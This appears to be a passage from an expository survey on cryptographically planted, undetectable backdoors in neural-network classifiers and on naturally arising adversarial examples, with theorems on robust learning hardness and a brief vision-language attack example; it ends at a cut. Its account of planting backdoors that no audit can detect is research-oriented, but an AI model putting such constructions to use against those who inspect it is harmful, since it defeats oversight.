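# Planted cryptographic backdoors and naturally arising adversarial vulnerability

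## Background: adversarial examples, backdoors and computational hardness

A classifier is a function that takes an input, such as an image or a loan application, and returns a label, such as "ambulance" or "approve". Many classifiers are neural networks, which consist of layers of simple numerical operations. A training procedure adjusts the network's parameters, called weights, until the network labels a large set of examples correctly. A network that does well on new inputs of the same kind can still fail on an adversarial example, which is an input that someone has altered slightly to mislead it. Researchers have known of this effect in deep networks since 2013, and it persists in far larger systems. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) presents an attack on a vision-language model, a system that processes images and text together. A small change to a picture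 of a military tank leads the model to describe an ambulance. The attacker needs to run calculations only through the part of the system that encodes images, which keeps the amount of computation low.

Natural vulnerability is the unintended tendency of an honestly trained model to give a wrong label when its input changes slightly. Cryptographers have proved that, under certain standard assumptions, a dishonest trainer can add a weakness deliberately, keep the means of using it secret, and hide it so well that no feasible test reveals it. Planted and natural weaknesses both let a small change to the input produce a wrong label, but that resemblance doesn't establish that the theory of one explains the other.

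### Adversarial examples and robust error

Let $X$ be an input drawn from some distribution $D$, let $f(X)$ be its correct label and let $h$ be the classifier. The ordinary error of $h$ is the probability that $h(X) \neq f(X)$. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, define a harsher measure, in which an adversary may first add a perturbation $z$ of size at most $\varepsilon$:

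$$\mathbb{P}_{X \sim D}\big(\exists\, z \text{ such that } \|z\| \le \varepsilon \text{ and } h(X+z) \neq f(X+z)\big).$$

This is the robust error, and robust learning is the task of finding an $h$ that makes it small. When $\varepsilon = 0$, it equals the ordinary error. An altered input $X+z$ on which the classifier errs is an adversarial example; some definitions also require that the alteration leave the correct label unchanged. The bars around $z$ denote a norm, which measures its size. Theoretical work often uses the Euclidean length, while experiments more often use the largest change to any single coordinate.

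The two errors can differ greatly. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the best defended classifier that Bubeck and colleagues could cite in 2018 correctly classified fewer than half of the images after changes on the order of 0.01 per coordinate. The best undefended classifiers of the time correctly classified more than 95% of unaltered images.

The formula accounts for whether a harmful $z$ exists, but not for how long an attacker would need to find it. In principle, a classifier could have a robust error near 1 even if no practical search could find any of its adversarial examples. This distinction is important when cryptography is involved.

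A linear classifier shows how small a harmful change can be. Suppose that inputs have 10,000 coordinates and that the classifier computes the score $w \cdot x$, where $w$ is a weight vector of length 1, and returns the sign of the score as its label. Take an input $x$ of length 100, so that a typical coordinate has size about 1. If $w$ points in a random direction, it lies almost at right angles to $x$, and the score has a typical size of

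$$\frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt{d}} = \frac{100}{\sqrt{10{,}000}} = 1.$$

Suppose the score is $+1$. Moving $x$ a distance $t$ in the direction $-w$ lowers the score by $t$, because $w$ has length 1. A step slightly longer than 1 therefore flips the label. This step is about 1% of the input's length and, spread over all the coordinates, changes each one by roughly 0.01.

Random noise of the same length, 1, moves the score by only about 0.01, for the same reason that the score was small to begin with. The noise would have to be about as long as the input to flip the label with any regularity. The adversary does better because its 10,000 tiny changes all push the score in the same direction.

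The same calculation carries over to functions that are only roughly linear. In *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021) give the general method, which is to step along the gradient (the direction in which $f(x)$ changes fastest) for a distance of about $|f(x)|/\|\nabla f(x)\|$. In the linear case, the gradient is $w$ and the distance is 1. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from $\ell^2$ Adversarial Perturbations* (2020) proves that, for certain networks with random weights, a path of length about $\|x\|/\sqrt{d}$ is enough, up to logarithmic factors. This is the same scaling as in the linear example. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) describes near-linearity as one of the earlier guesses about why adversarial examples are so common.

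The example depends on $w$ being random, whereas training fits the weights to the data. If $w$ pointed in the same direction as $x$, the score would be 100 and an attack would need a step of length 100. High dimension makes attacks with small steps possible, but the arithmetic alone doesn't show that a trained network is vulnerable to them.

The opposite of an ordinary adversarial example is an invariance-based one, a pair of clearly different inputs that a model maps to almost the same output. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, call distinct inputs $x$ and $x'$ a $\delta$-colliding pair for a model $M$ when $\|M(x') - M(x)\| \le \delta$. If coordinates can take any real value, the linear classifier above has many such pairs, because any step at right angles to $w$ does not change the score. For suitable models, finding such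 pairs becomes hard when the inputs must be whole numbers from a limited range, as pixel intensities are.

### Backdoors

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, define a backdoor as a pair of algorithms. One of them, Backdoor, is a training procedure. It draws on data as an honest procedure would, but it returns a secret string, the backdoor key, along with the classifier $\tilde{h}$. The other, Activate, takes any input $x$ and the key and returns a nearby input $x'$, within a fixed distance $\gamma$ of $x$, such that

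$$\tilde{h}(x') = -\tilde{h}(x),$$

where the two possible labels are $+1$ and $-1$. If the classifier had labelled $x$ correctly, $x'$ is an adversarial example. Bogdanov and colleagues keep the same structure but ask Activate for a colliding partner of $x$ instead of a nearby input with the opposite label.

The standard example is a bank that pays an outside firm to train a loan-approval model. The bank can check the model's accuracy on customer records it held back. The firm keeps the key to the backdoor and can later use it to find and sell customers a small edit to their applications, perhaps to the last digits of the amount requested, that turns a refusal into an approval.

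For such a scheme to survive inspection, the backdoored model has to look like one produced by an honest training procedure, Train, and undetectability is always defined relative to such a procedure. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient test can distinguish backdoored models from honestly trained ones by submitting inputs and reading the outputs. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient test can do so even with access to all the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues achieve black-box undetectability with digital signatures and, for some simple networks, white-box undetectability by tampering with the random numbers used in training.

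They also argue that their backdoors differ in kind from the adversarial examples that arise in ordinary training. Anyone can look for a natural adversarial example, but producing a backdoored input requires the key. A model can contain a backdoor even if an honestly trained version would have had no adversarial examples. Proof that the trainer ran the prescribed algorithm on the prescribed data does not rule out a backdoor, because the trainer may have tampered with the randomness. The change to the input can also be much smaller, about $d^{\epsilon}$ for a small $\epsilon > 0$, compared with about $\sqrt{d}$ for natural examples.

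The figure of $\sqrt{d}$ comes from a general fact about high-dimensional spaces, which *Backdoors in ML Models* (Choi and Wu, 2026) explains for strings of $n$ independent random bits. If a classifier errs on just 1% of all strings, then almost every string is within some multiple of $\sqrt{n}$ bit flips of one it misclassifies. For $n = 10{,}000$, 300 flips are enough for nearly 99% of strings. The argument assumes independent coordinates, but neighbouring pixels are correlated, so it makes natural adversarial examples plausible without establishing how large the perturbations must be in photographs. The inventors of the construction were not trying to explain natural fragility, and told The Next Web (2022) that they wanted to study problems that "do not arise by accident".

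### Efficient algorithms and one-way functions

All these definitions limit the tester to efficient algorithms, meaning those whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem size $n$. At $n = 100$, an algorithm that takes $n^3$ steps needs a million of them, while one that takes $2^n$ steps needs about $10^{30}$, too many to finish in practice. Cryptographers also allow the tester a tiny chance of success. *Computationally secure cryptography* (Kiffer, 2017) gives the usual criterion: a probability is negligible if it eventually falls below $1/n^c$ for every constant $c$. For example, $1/2^n$ is negligible, but $1/n^2$ is not. Cryptographers use this criterion because repeating an attack a polynomial number of times cannot turn a negligible chance into a useful one. Both efficiency and negligibility describe growth as $n$ increases, so they mean little for a particular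 network of fixed size until someone works out how large $n$ has to be.

A one-way function is easy to compute and hard to invert. Garg (2026), in *One-Way Functions*, motivates the idea with password hashing. A computer should be able to hash a password quickly, but a thief who steals the hash should have no efficient way to recover the password. Most cryptography requires one-way functions to exist, and for some of it, such as digital signatures, no stronger assumption is needed.

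Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, and *Open questions* (Corrigan-Gibbs and Kalai, 2025) begins its survey of unsolved problems in cryptography with them. Some backdoor proofs assume only that some one-way function exists. Others assume that a particular problem is hard, such as finding short vectors in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The more specific assumptions are more vulnerable. *AI Could End Encryption as We Know It* (AI Frontiers, 2026) argues that AI systems, which have recently resolved mathematical problems that people had failed to resolve for decades, might break the assumptions behind public-key encryption. Such a break would remove the reason to believe that a backdoor stays hidden, but the backdoor theorem would still be true, because it has the form "if this problem is hard, no efficient test works".

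### Two kinds of indistinguishability

Training involves random choices, so a training procedure produces a probability distribution over models, and the customer receives one draw from it. The question for a tester is whether that draw came from the honest distribution $P$ or the backdoored distribution $Q$. The statistical distance between them, also known as total variation distance, is the largest advantage that any test $A$ can achieve, whatever its running time:

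$$\max_{A}\,\big|\Pr[A(P)=1]-\Pr[A(Q)=1]\big|.$$

Suppose a die is either fair or loaded to show a six with probability 1/5 instead of 1/6, with the other faces equally likely. The best test on a single roll is to guess "loaded" when a six comes up. Its advantage is $1/5 - 1/6 = 1/30$, which is the statistical distance between the two distributions. Two distributions are statistically indistinguishable when this distance is close to zero.

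Computational indistinguishability is a weaker requirement, under which every efficient test must have only a negligible advantage in telling two distributions apart. The distributions can still differ greatly. Quanta Magazine's *In Neural Networks, Unbreakable Locks Can Hide Invisible Doors* describes one such pair. Random draws from a Gaussian distribution in many dimensions form a featureless fuzzy ball. Draws from a second distribution, the "Gaussian pancakes", seem to form the same ball, but it is striped when viewed from one particular angle. A tester with unlimited time could find that angle by trying them all, but an efficient tester cannot find it if the lattice problems behind the construction are as hard as cryptographers believe. Anyone who already knows the angle can see the stripes immediately.

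Applied to models, the stronger notion gives statistical undetectability, which means that the honest and backdoored models have nearly the same distribution and no test, however long it runs, can distinguish them well. Bogdanov and colleagues require the distance between the distributions to shrink towards zero as the network grows, but not to become negligible in the cryptographic sense, and they give an efficient test that has a small advantage against their own construction.

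Limits on computing power still matter when a backdoor is statistically undetectable. An adversary with unlimited time could find the key by trying every possibility, and the trainer would then have no advantage over anyone else. In a backdoor proof, hardness can hide the fact that a model has a backdoor, and it can also keep outsiders from finding and using the weakness. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa use it only for the second purpose.

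### Three claims about planted and natural weaknesses

Results of this kind invite three different conclusions, which are easy to run together because each of them connects computational hardness with fragile networks.

**(a) Computational hardness causes natural vulnerability.** Bubeck and colleagues suggest that adversarial examples may be "an unavoidable byproduct of computational limitations of learning algorithms", one of four possible explanations they consider. In this explanation, a robust classifier exists and the training data contain enough information to identify it, but no efficient algorithm can learn it from the data. The explanation involves no dishonest trainer and no key. The claim is about learning tasks, so whether it applies to real systems depends on whether tasks such as recognising objects in photographs are hard in this sense.

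**(b) Honest networks contain the same hidden weaknesses as backdoored ones.** Bogdanov and colleagues state a version of this for the class of networks they study. Every such network, whether or not it was tampered with, contains colliding pairs of inputs that no efficient algorithm can find. A trainer who plants a backdoor would then know of a weakness, but the network would have had one anyway. This claim is about what a finished network contains, regardless of how hard the learning task was. It might hold for only one kind of weakness, since colliding pairs that nobody can find differ from the altered tank picture, which an attacker found by ordinary optimisation.

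**(c) Planted backdoors limit what any audit of a model can show.** Goldwasser and colleagues consider an ideal training algorithm whose classifiers have no adversarial examples. If a trainer can plant a backdoor that is undetectable relative to that algorithm, the trainer can produce a second classifier that has an adversarial example near every input but that no efficient test can distinguish from the robust one. An efficient audit that reliably passed robust classifiers and failed fragile ones would be such a test. They call this a "significant theoretical roadblock" to certifying robustness. The argument starts from honest training that works perfectly, so it does not depend on why ordinary networks are fragile, and (c) could be true even if (a) and (b) were both false.

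## Proofs that some robust learning tasks are computationally hard

Claim (a), that computational hardness causes natural vulnerability, started as one entry in a list. Bubeck and colleagues set out four mutually exclusive reasons why every classification algorithm known in 2018 produced models with adversarial examples:

1. No robust classifier exists.
2. A robust classifier exists, but identifying it takes too much training data.
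3. A modest amount of data is enough to identify it, but the computation is intractable.
4. An efficient method exists, and nobody has found it yet.

Alhussein Fawzi and colleagues gave an argument for hypothesis 1. They modelled images as the output of a generator fed with Gaussian noise. In many dimensions, any division of Gaussian noise into two sizeable classes leaves most points close to the boundary, so no classifier can resist small changes to the noise. The size of the resulting change to the image depends on how strongly the generator stretches distances. Bubeck and colleagues doubt that this change is small for real photographs, because people seem to classify photographs robustly and with few errors.

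They prove, against hypothesis 2, that the number of examples needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate classifiers. A candidate that fails under perturbation on at least 10% of inputs has at most a $0.9^{300}$ chance, or about $2 \times 10^{-14}$, of passing 300 random examples, so even among a billion candidates it is very unlikely that a bad one passes. If a neural network can generate the data of each class, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the generator's number of weights times its number of layers. That is polynomial, although a generator with a billion weights would still need billions of examples. The procedure also has to test every candidate, and the list can be exponentially long. If hypothesis 3 is true, no learner can do much better.

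### Learning from averages

Mathematicians can rarely prove that a problem has no efficient algorithm, so they usually either assume that some well-studied problem is hard or restrict the kind of algorithm. Bubeck and colleagues restrict the algorithm, using Michael Kearns's statistical query model. In this model, a learner chooses a function $\psi(x,y)$ of an input and its label, with values between 0 and 1, and receives only the average of $\psi$ over the whole distribution, to within an error $\tau$, rather than individual examples. It could request, for instance, the share of pictures that have the label "ambulance" and a bright top-left pixel. Gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, fits the model because each step depends on an average over examples. With real data, a learner can simulate $T$ queries from about $T/\tau^2$ examples.

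The theorem holds for any robustness level $M$ and any small $\varepsilon$. There is a classification task on inputs with $d$ coordinates, of typical length $\sqrt{d}$, such that:

- a linear classifier solves the task without an adversary, and a polynomial-time algorithm learns it;
- a number of examples polynomial in $d$ is enough to identify a classifier that resists every perturbation of Euclidean length $M$;
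- a statistical query algorithm needs exponentially many queries to find a classifier that resists even perturbations of length $\varepsilon$.

The last point holds even when the answers are exponentially precise, which is more help than any polynomial amount of data could give.

The construction begins with two distributions on the number line that both resemble a Gaussian but whose values are separated by a gap. For example, let $A$ take the values $+1$ and $-1$ with probability 1/2 each, and let $B$ take the value 0 with probability 2/3 and the values $\pm\sqrt{3}$ with probability 1/6 each. Both have mean 0, variance 1 and third moment 0, as does a standard Gaussian, so a test based on those three quantities cannot tell any of them apart. Yet the closest values of $A$ and $B$ differ by $\sqrt{3} - 1 \approx 0.73$. To match more moments, Bubeck and colleagues place the values at the zeros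 of consecutive Hermite polynomials, a family closely related to the Gaussian. Matching $m$ moments shrinks the gap only to about $1/\sqrt{m}$. They then blur each distribution slightly with Gaussian noise.

The construction then hides these distributions in a random $k$-dimensional subspace of a high-dimensional space. Along each of the $k$ directions, it draws the coordinate from $A$ for one class and from $B$ for the other, and it fills the remaining directions with Gaussian noise. With 100 hidden directions and a gap of 0.73 in each, points from the two classes lie at least 7.3 apart, so anyone who knows the subspace can classify robustly. The design is related to the Gaussian pancakes, whose stripes also appear only along a hidden direction.

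A learner who does not know the subspace has to find it by asking for averages of functions $\psi$. Because the low moments of the data match those of a Gaussian, the average of $\psi$ is almost the same as on pure Gaussian noise unless $\psi$ lines up with the hidden directions. The space contains exponentially many nearly orthogonal subspaces, and one query can reliably detect only a tiny fraction of them, so the learner needs exponentially many queries.

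So far, even ordinary learning is hard in this construction, which does not match real classifiers. Bubeck and colleagues therefore append one more coordinate, equal to 0 for one class and to a small number $\rho$ for the other. A linear classifier can then predict the label from this coordinate alone. But an adversary who may change the input by slightly more than $\rho$ can overwrite the coordinate, so a robust learner must again search for the subspace.

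The theorem needs no unproved assumption, but it covers only one type of algorithm. It doesn't cover nearest-neighbour classification, for example, which compares individual examples. Bubeck and colleagues expect that method to fail too, because distances to the two classes have very similar distributions. In 2018, the only problems they knew of that were exponentially hard in this model but had fast algorithms outside it involved linear equations over finite fields. The guaranteed robustness is also small, at most about $\sqrt{\log d}$. For $d = 10{,}000$ that is about 3, ignoring constants, while the input vector has length 100.

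### A label in a pseudorandom string

Later in 2018, Bubeck, Lee and colleagues replaced the restricted model with a cryptographic assumption and obtained much greater robustness from a simpler construction (*Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*). A pseudorandom generator is an efficient function that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that no efficient test can distinguish from truly random bits. Suppose a generator turns 50-bit seeds into 100-bit strings. Class 1 consists of its outputs, and class 0 of random 100-bit strings.

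A robust classifier for this task exists because the outputs are sparse, with at most $2^{50}$ of them among $2^{100}$ strings. About 79 million strings lie within five bit flips of any given output, so the outputs and their neighbours cover at most about one string in 14 million. A classifier that answers "1" whenever the input is within two flips of some output is therefore almost always right, even after an adversary flips two bits. For longer strings, the tolerable number of flips grows in proportion to the length. Measured by Euclidean distance, the perturbation can be comparable in size to the input.

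To apply this rule, however, a classifier would have to search an enormous list of outputs, and by the definition of a pseudorandom generator, no efficient classifier can do better than chance. Bubeck, Lee and colleagues add this case to the original list of hypotheses as hypothesis 1′, that robust classifiers exist but none is efficient to compute.

Hypothesis 3 requires an efficient robust classifier that learners cannot find. The proof therefore uses a generator with a trapdoor, a secret that lets its holder recognise the outputs. The Blum–Blum–Shub generator uses a number $N$, the product of two secret primes. The seed fixes a starting number. The generator then repeatedly takes square roots modulo $N$, always choosing the root that is itself a square, and outputs one bit per step, 0 if the number is even and 1 if it is odd.

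Take $N = 253 = 11 \times 23$ and the starting number 108. The successive roots are

$$234,\ 71,\ 202,\ 31,\ 36,\ 236,\ 81,\ 9,$$

and each is the square root of the number before it. For example, $234^2 = 54{,}756$, which leaves a remainder of 108 on division by 253. The output is 01010011. An input from class 1 consists of a flag bit 1, the seed for 108 and these eight bits. An input from class 0 consists of a flag bit 0 followed by random bits.

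Anyone can classify such an input by reading the flag. Someone who knows the factors 11 and 23 can also classify it by computing the square roots efficiently, regenerating the eight bits from the seed and comparing. With realistic numbers, which are hundreds of digits long, nobody knows an efficient way to do this without the factors. The exact assumption, called quadratic residuosity, is that it is hard to distinguish squares modulo $N$ from certain non-squares.

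If an adversary sets the flag to 0 on every input, the flag no longer contains any information, and the learner has to tell pseudorandom bits from random ones without the factors. Under the assumption, every polynomial-time learning algorithm has an accuracy close to chance on some task in the family. The difficulty is computational, since a number of examples proportional to $n$ is enough to determine the right classifier. This follows from the logarithmic rule, because the secret has about $n$ bits and there are therefore about $2^n$ candidate classifiers.

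### Repairing the construction

Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, noticed a weakness in this argument. The holder of the factors can recognise an intact string, but the adversary may also flip bits in the seed, and the regenerated bits then look nothing like those in the input. The holder can try undoing every possible set of flips. In a string of 1,000 bits, there are about 166 million ways to choose three flipped bits, which a computer can check, and about $2.6 \times 10^{23}$ ways to choose ten. The efficient classifier therefore corrects only a constant number of flips. Whether a better one exists for this task appears to depend on open questions in computational number theory.

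Their repair uses an error-correcting code, which adds redundancy to a message so that a reader can recover it after some of its bits have changed. It also replaces the generator with a pseudorandom function $F_k$, which returns a bit for every string $x$ and looks random to anyone without the key $k$. The two classes are

$$D_0:\ \big(0,\ \mathrm{Encode}(x, F_k(x))\big), \qquad D_1:\ \big(1,\ \mathrm{Encode}(x, 1-F_k(x))\big).$$

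Suppose $x = 1011$ and $F_k(x) = 1$. An input from class 0 contains the codeword for 10111, and an input from class 1 contains the codeword for 10110. Someone with the key can decode the message, compute $F_k(1011)$ and check whether it matches the last bit. The code corrects errors in up to an eighth of its bits, so with a 1,000-bit codeword the classifier withstands 125 flips. A learner without the key can rely only on the flag, and once the adversary erases it, the learner has to predict a pseudorandom function. This version requires only that one-way functions exist. If $F_k$ is replaced with a function that no efficient algorithm can compute on random inputs, no efficient robust classifier exists for the task, and that result requires no cryptographic assumption.

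Degwekar and colleagues point out that the difficulty of the pseudorandom-function task has little to do with perturbations, because nobody could learn the function without the flag even if there were no adversary. They therefore give another task, based on learning parity with noise, which is the problem of distinguishing slightly corrupted codewords of a random linear code from random strings. One class contains the codewords of such a code, and the other contains the same codewords with every bit inverted. Without noise, a learner can work out the code from examples by linear algebra, then classify perfectly and even generate new examples of both classes. Once an adversary flips a few random bits, no efficiently learned classifier does better than chance, so even a complete model of how each class looks does not help a learner classify robustly. A secret trapdoor still allows efficient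 classification when the number of flips is of order $\sqrt{m}$ in a string of $m$ bits.

### From a hard task back to cryptography

All of these constructions put cryptography into a learning task. Degwekar and colleagues also prove a converse, in which a hard task yields cryptography. They show that one-way functions exist if a task with classes $D_0$ and $D_1$ meets two conditions. First, some classifier $R$ withstands all perturbations up to a given size on at least 90% of the inputs from each class. Second, an efficient adversary $P$, fixed in advance, can perturb inputs so that no efficiently learned classifier labels them correctly more than 60% of the time.

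The proof compares the perturbed classes $P(D_0)$ and $P(D_1)$. Since $R$ still works after the perturbation, it outputs 1 on at least 90% of the inputs in $P(D_1)$ and at most 10% of those in $P(D_0)$, so the statistical distance between the two is at least 0.8. An efficient test is right at most 60% of the time, only slightly better than guessing, so its advantage is at most 0.2. A known theorem gives a one-way function from any pair of efficiently samplable distributions that are far apart statistically but close computationally. Roughly, the function takes a secret bit $b$ and some random choices and outputs a sample from $P(D_b)$. Someone who could invert it would learn $b$ from the sample, which no efficient test can do reliably.

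The task would also give a form of public-key encryption if the sender could generate fresh examples and someone could create the task together with its robust classifier. To send the bit $b$, the sender would draw a fresh example from $D_b$ and apply $P$, and the receiver would decrypt with $R$. Degwekar and colleagues note that creating the task and classifier together may be impossible when the task occurs naturally.

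The converse can be applied to photographs, with human vision as $R$. If image classifiers were fragile because robust learning is computationally hard, an efficient program could alter photographs so that people still recognised them but every efficiently trained network performed close to chance. One-way functions could then be built from photographs, which Degwekar and colleagues would find very surprising. They suggest the optimistic reading, hypothesis 4, that where a robust classifier exists for a natural task, an efficient algorithm can find it, but researchers have yet to discover that algorithm.

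This is an argument from implausibility, and its strength depends on how well real attacks fit the theorem's assumptions. The theorem requires a single adversary that defeats every efficient learner, but typical attacks on image classifiers compute the perturbation from the gradient of one model. If the adversary $P$ may depend on the classifier it attacks, Degwekar and colleagues do not know how to obtain one-way functions, and images could then be hard to classify robustly without yielding any cryptography. The partial success of adversarial training, which trains a network on perturbed examples, does suggest that photographs are easier than the constructed tasks, on which every efficient learner falls to chance.

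Another difficulty is that a one-way function needs an algorithm that produces the samples, whereas photographs come from cameras. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) proves a different converse that faces the same problem. It studies transferable attacks, in which one procedure produces inputs that look like ordinary data yet fool every defender within a given computational limit. Any task with such an attack yields two distributions that are far apart but computationally indistinguishable. Sampling from them requires access to the task's data, so it is unclear whether a usable pseudorandom generator follows.

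### Hardness on the side of the classifier

Computational limits also apply to the attacker. In *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019) construct classifiers with adversarial examples that no efficient attacker can find. They start with any classifier $h$ that is vulnerable to a few changed bits. To each input $x$ they attach a public key and a short digital signature of $x$, a string that only the holder of a secret key can produce but that anyone can verify with the public key. The new classifier checks the signature, returns $h(x)$ if it is valid and otherwise reports tampering.

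An attacker who changes $x$ needs a valid signature for the changed input, and forging one is infeasible. The attacker might instead replace the public key with one whose secret key the attacker knows, so Garg and colleagues store the public key in an error-correcting code. Replacing it then requires changing a constant fraction of the stored bits, which is more than the attacker is allowed to change. The error rate against efficient attackers stays essentially at the ordinary error of $h$. An attacker with unlimited time can find a valid signature by trying them all, and because signatures are short, replacing the old one adds few changed bits to the original attack.

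A system that reads traffic signs may not be able to report tampering instead of giving a label. In a second construction, the classifier must always give a label, which indicates whether the input contains a valid signature, repeated many times. This classifier makes no errors on unaltered inputs and has negligible error against efficient attackers. An attacker with unlimited computing power, however, can forge a signature for every input that lacks one, causing errors on half of all inputs. Robust error can therefore be much higher than the error a realistic attacker could cause.

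Garg and colleagues also apply their first construction to a task of the kind that Degwekar and colleagues built. Every efficient learner for the resulting task produces a classifier with adversarial examples, even though some classifier for it is safe from efficient attackers.

Conversely, if unlimited attackers succeed noticeably more often than efficient ones, then NP, the class of problems whose solutions are easy to check, is hard on average. To prove this, one can write the question of whether a classifier $h$ has an adversarial example near $x$ as a logical formula whose solutions are the adversarial examples. The gap between attackers means that some of these formulas have solutions that efficient algorithms cannot find. Garg and colleagues combine many of them to generate formulas that almost always have a solution but that no efficient algorithm can solve. They leave open whether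 one-way functions follow, and whether anything similar can protect image classifiers. Ordinary networks currently lack such protection, since attackers find adversarial examples for them by following gradients. Signatures can also help attackers, as in the black-box backdoors of Goldwasser and colleagues.

Głuch, Goldwasser and Struss compare attackers and defenders when one side has a larger computing budget, in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (first posted in 2025, revised in 2026). The attacker may submit any input, with no limit on the perturbation, and the defender may flag suspicious inputs. They prove that at least one of two statements holds for every classification task that is learnable within the relevant budget. Either an attacker with a budget of order $S$ can fool all defenders with budgets well below $\sqrt{S}$, using inputs that these defenders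 flag about as often as natural ones, or a defender with a budget of order $S$ can withstand all attackers with budgets well below $\sqrt{S}$. Głuch and colleagues had earlier proved a version with a third possibility, a watermark that lets the maker of a model prove ownership.

The proof treats the contest as a game in which each side chooses a small program. The attacker wants wrong labels and few flags, and the defender wants the opposite. By the minimax theorem, the game has a value, and each side has a nearly optimal strategy that picks at random from a fairly short list of programs. A program with the larger budget can run that strategy. If the value favours the attacker, the attacker's strategy fools every small defender. If it favours the defender, the defender publishes an ordinary learned classifier and tosses a private coin to choose between two checks. One flags an input when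 the defender's strategy flags it, and the other flags an input when the strategy's label differs from the classifier's. The second check works only because each input has a single correct label. For tasks with many valid answers, such as text generation, Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss use several cryptographic assumptions to construct a counterexample in which neither side wins when the gap in budgets is slightly less than quadratic.

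They also construct a classification task with a transferable attack, using the same trick as the earlier hardness results. A natural input contains its label in both plain and encrypted form. The attacker replaces the plain copy with a random bit, and a defender who cannot decrypt the other copy cannot detect the change.

The general theorem's guarantees are weak in absolute terms. With one choice of constants, the attack makes small defenders err at least 10% of the time while changing their flag rates by at most 0.01. The alternative is a defence against which every small attacker either leaves the error at 25% or less, or changes the flag rate by at least 0.00005 (one input in 20,000). The theorem also does not explain why small perturbations work, because the attacker need not stay close to a natural input.

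### Whether robustness needs more data

Hypothesis 2 remained partly open after 2018, because the logarithmic rule of Bubeck and colleagues needs a finite or nearly finite list of candidates. The usual measure of the richness of an infinite class of classifiers is its VC dimension $d$, the largest number of points that classifiers in the class can label in every possible way. (In this setting $d$ does not stand for the number of coordinates.) In ordinary learning, if some classifier in the class makes no errors, the number of examples needed to reach error $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$ is of order

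$$\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\epsilon}.$$

Hanneke and Shaeiri (2026), in *Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates*, prove that the same number of examples, up to a constant factor, is enough for robust learning against any kind of perturbation, provided that some classifier in the class is perfectly robust. They prove a matching result for the case where no classifier in the class is perfectly robust. Montasser (2026), in *Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity*, proved the bound for the perfectly robust case slightly earlier by a different method. Before these two papers, the best bound could grow exponentially with $d$.

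The obvious method, choosing a classifier from the class that withstands every perturbation of the training examples, can fail on new examples even when $d = 1$. Hanneke and Shaeiri apply it many times instead. They take every subset of the $m$ training examples, fit a robust classifier to each and let all $2^m$ classifiers vote. To bound the error of the vote, they remove one example at a time and ask whether the classifiers trained without it get some perturbation of it wrong. Let $q$ be the number of examples for which the vote fails in this way. The proof bounds $q$ as follows:

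1. When the vote fails on an example, at least half of the subsets that omit it produce a wrong classifier. An average subset therefore errs on at least $q/4$ of these examples, and it follows that at least one subset in 16 errs on $q/5$ or more.
2. A class of VC dimension $d$ can produce only about $(eq/d)^d$ different patterns of errors on $q$ points, far fewer than $2^q$ when $q$ is large, so some pattern with at least $q/5$ errors must occur for many subsets.
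3. A classifier never errs on an example in its own training subset. Every subset that produces the pattern must omit all of those $q/5$ or more examples, and only a fraction $2^{-q/5}$ of subsets do so.

These facts imply that $q \le 60d$. The vote therefore fails on a number of examples that does not grow with $m$, so its error rate falls in proportion to $d/m$.

Learning from less data can require much more computation. A vote over $2^m$ classifiers is impossible in practice, though a random sample of subsets is enough. The number of subsets needed depends on the dual VC dimension $d^*$. For many natural classes $d^*$ is equal to $d$ or not much larger, but it can be as large as $2^{d+1}-1$. Montasser proves that for some classes, a learner that works only through a robust training routine must call that routine at least $d^*$ times, however many examples it has. With $d = 20$, that can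 mean about two million training runs, while ordinary learning needs only three.

Each run must also find a classifier that withstands every allowed perturbation of its training examples, and both papers assume a routine that does this. For the tasks built on secret keys, the routine would have to recover the key or something equivalent, so it would have to perform the computation that is intractable under hypothesis 3.

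The theorem also doesn't settle how much data is needed to learn from photographs, because it concerns the worst case over all distributions. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues had studied two well-separated Gaussian clouds, for which ordinary learning needs only one example but robust learning needs a number that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of coordinates. The results are consistent because ordinary learning already needs many examples in the worst case, where robustness multiplies that number by at most a constant factor. When the distribution is easy and ordinary learning needs few examples, robustness can require many times more. Hanneke and Shaeiri note that adversarially trained networks often do much worse on new perturbed images than on perturbed images from their training set.

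### The distance from engineered tasks to natural data

The hardness theorems show that hypothesis 3 is coherent and, under standard assumptions, true of some tasks. Those tasks differ from image and text classification in ways that matter for the explanation. Most of them have a flag that reveals the label, and the adversary can erase it with the same tiny change on every input. A photograph of an ambulance has no single pixel that reveals its label. It might contain many faint clues that predict the label and are easy to disturb, but showing this would require evidence from photographs.

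In the pseudorandom tasks, no efficient algorithm can learn from the rest of the input without the flag, even if nobody tampers with it. The noisy-codeword task has no flag, but random noise alone defeats every efficient learner. In the previous section's linear example, by contrast, noise of the same length as a successful attack hardly changes the score.

Bubeck and colleagues consider the most important open question to be whether a similar hardness result holds for natural distributions. They think it is especially difficult because researchers do not agree on what a natural distribution of images is. Until someone identifies a hard problem inside image or text data, hypothesis 3 remains one possible cause of fragility in those domains, and the lack of a good enough training method is another.

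## Proofs that a trainer can plant an undetectable weakness

Goldwasser and colleagues consider a trainer who could deliver a good classifier but chooses to deliver one with a backdoor, unlike the honest learner in the hardness theorems, who cannot find a robust classifier. Their black-box construction adds a check based on digital signatures to any finished model. Their white-box construction works only for certain simple networks and changes just the random numbers that the training algorithm draws.

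### A check that only the key holder can pass

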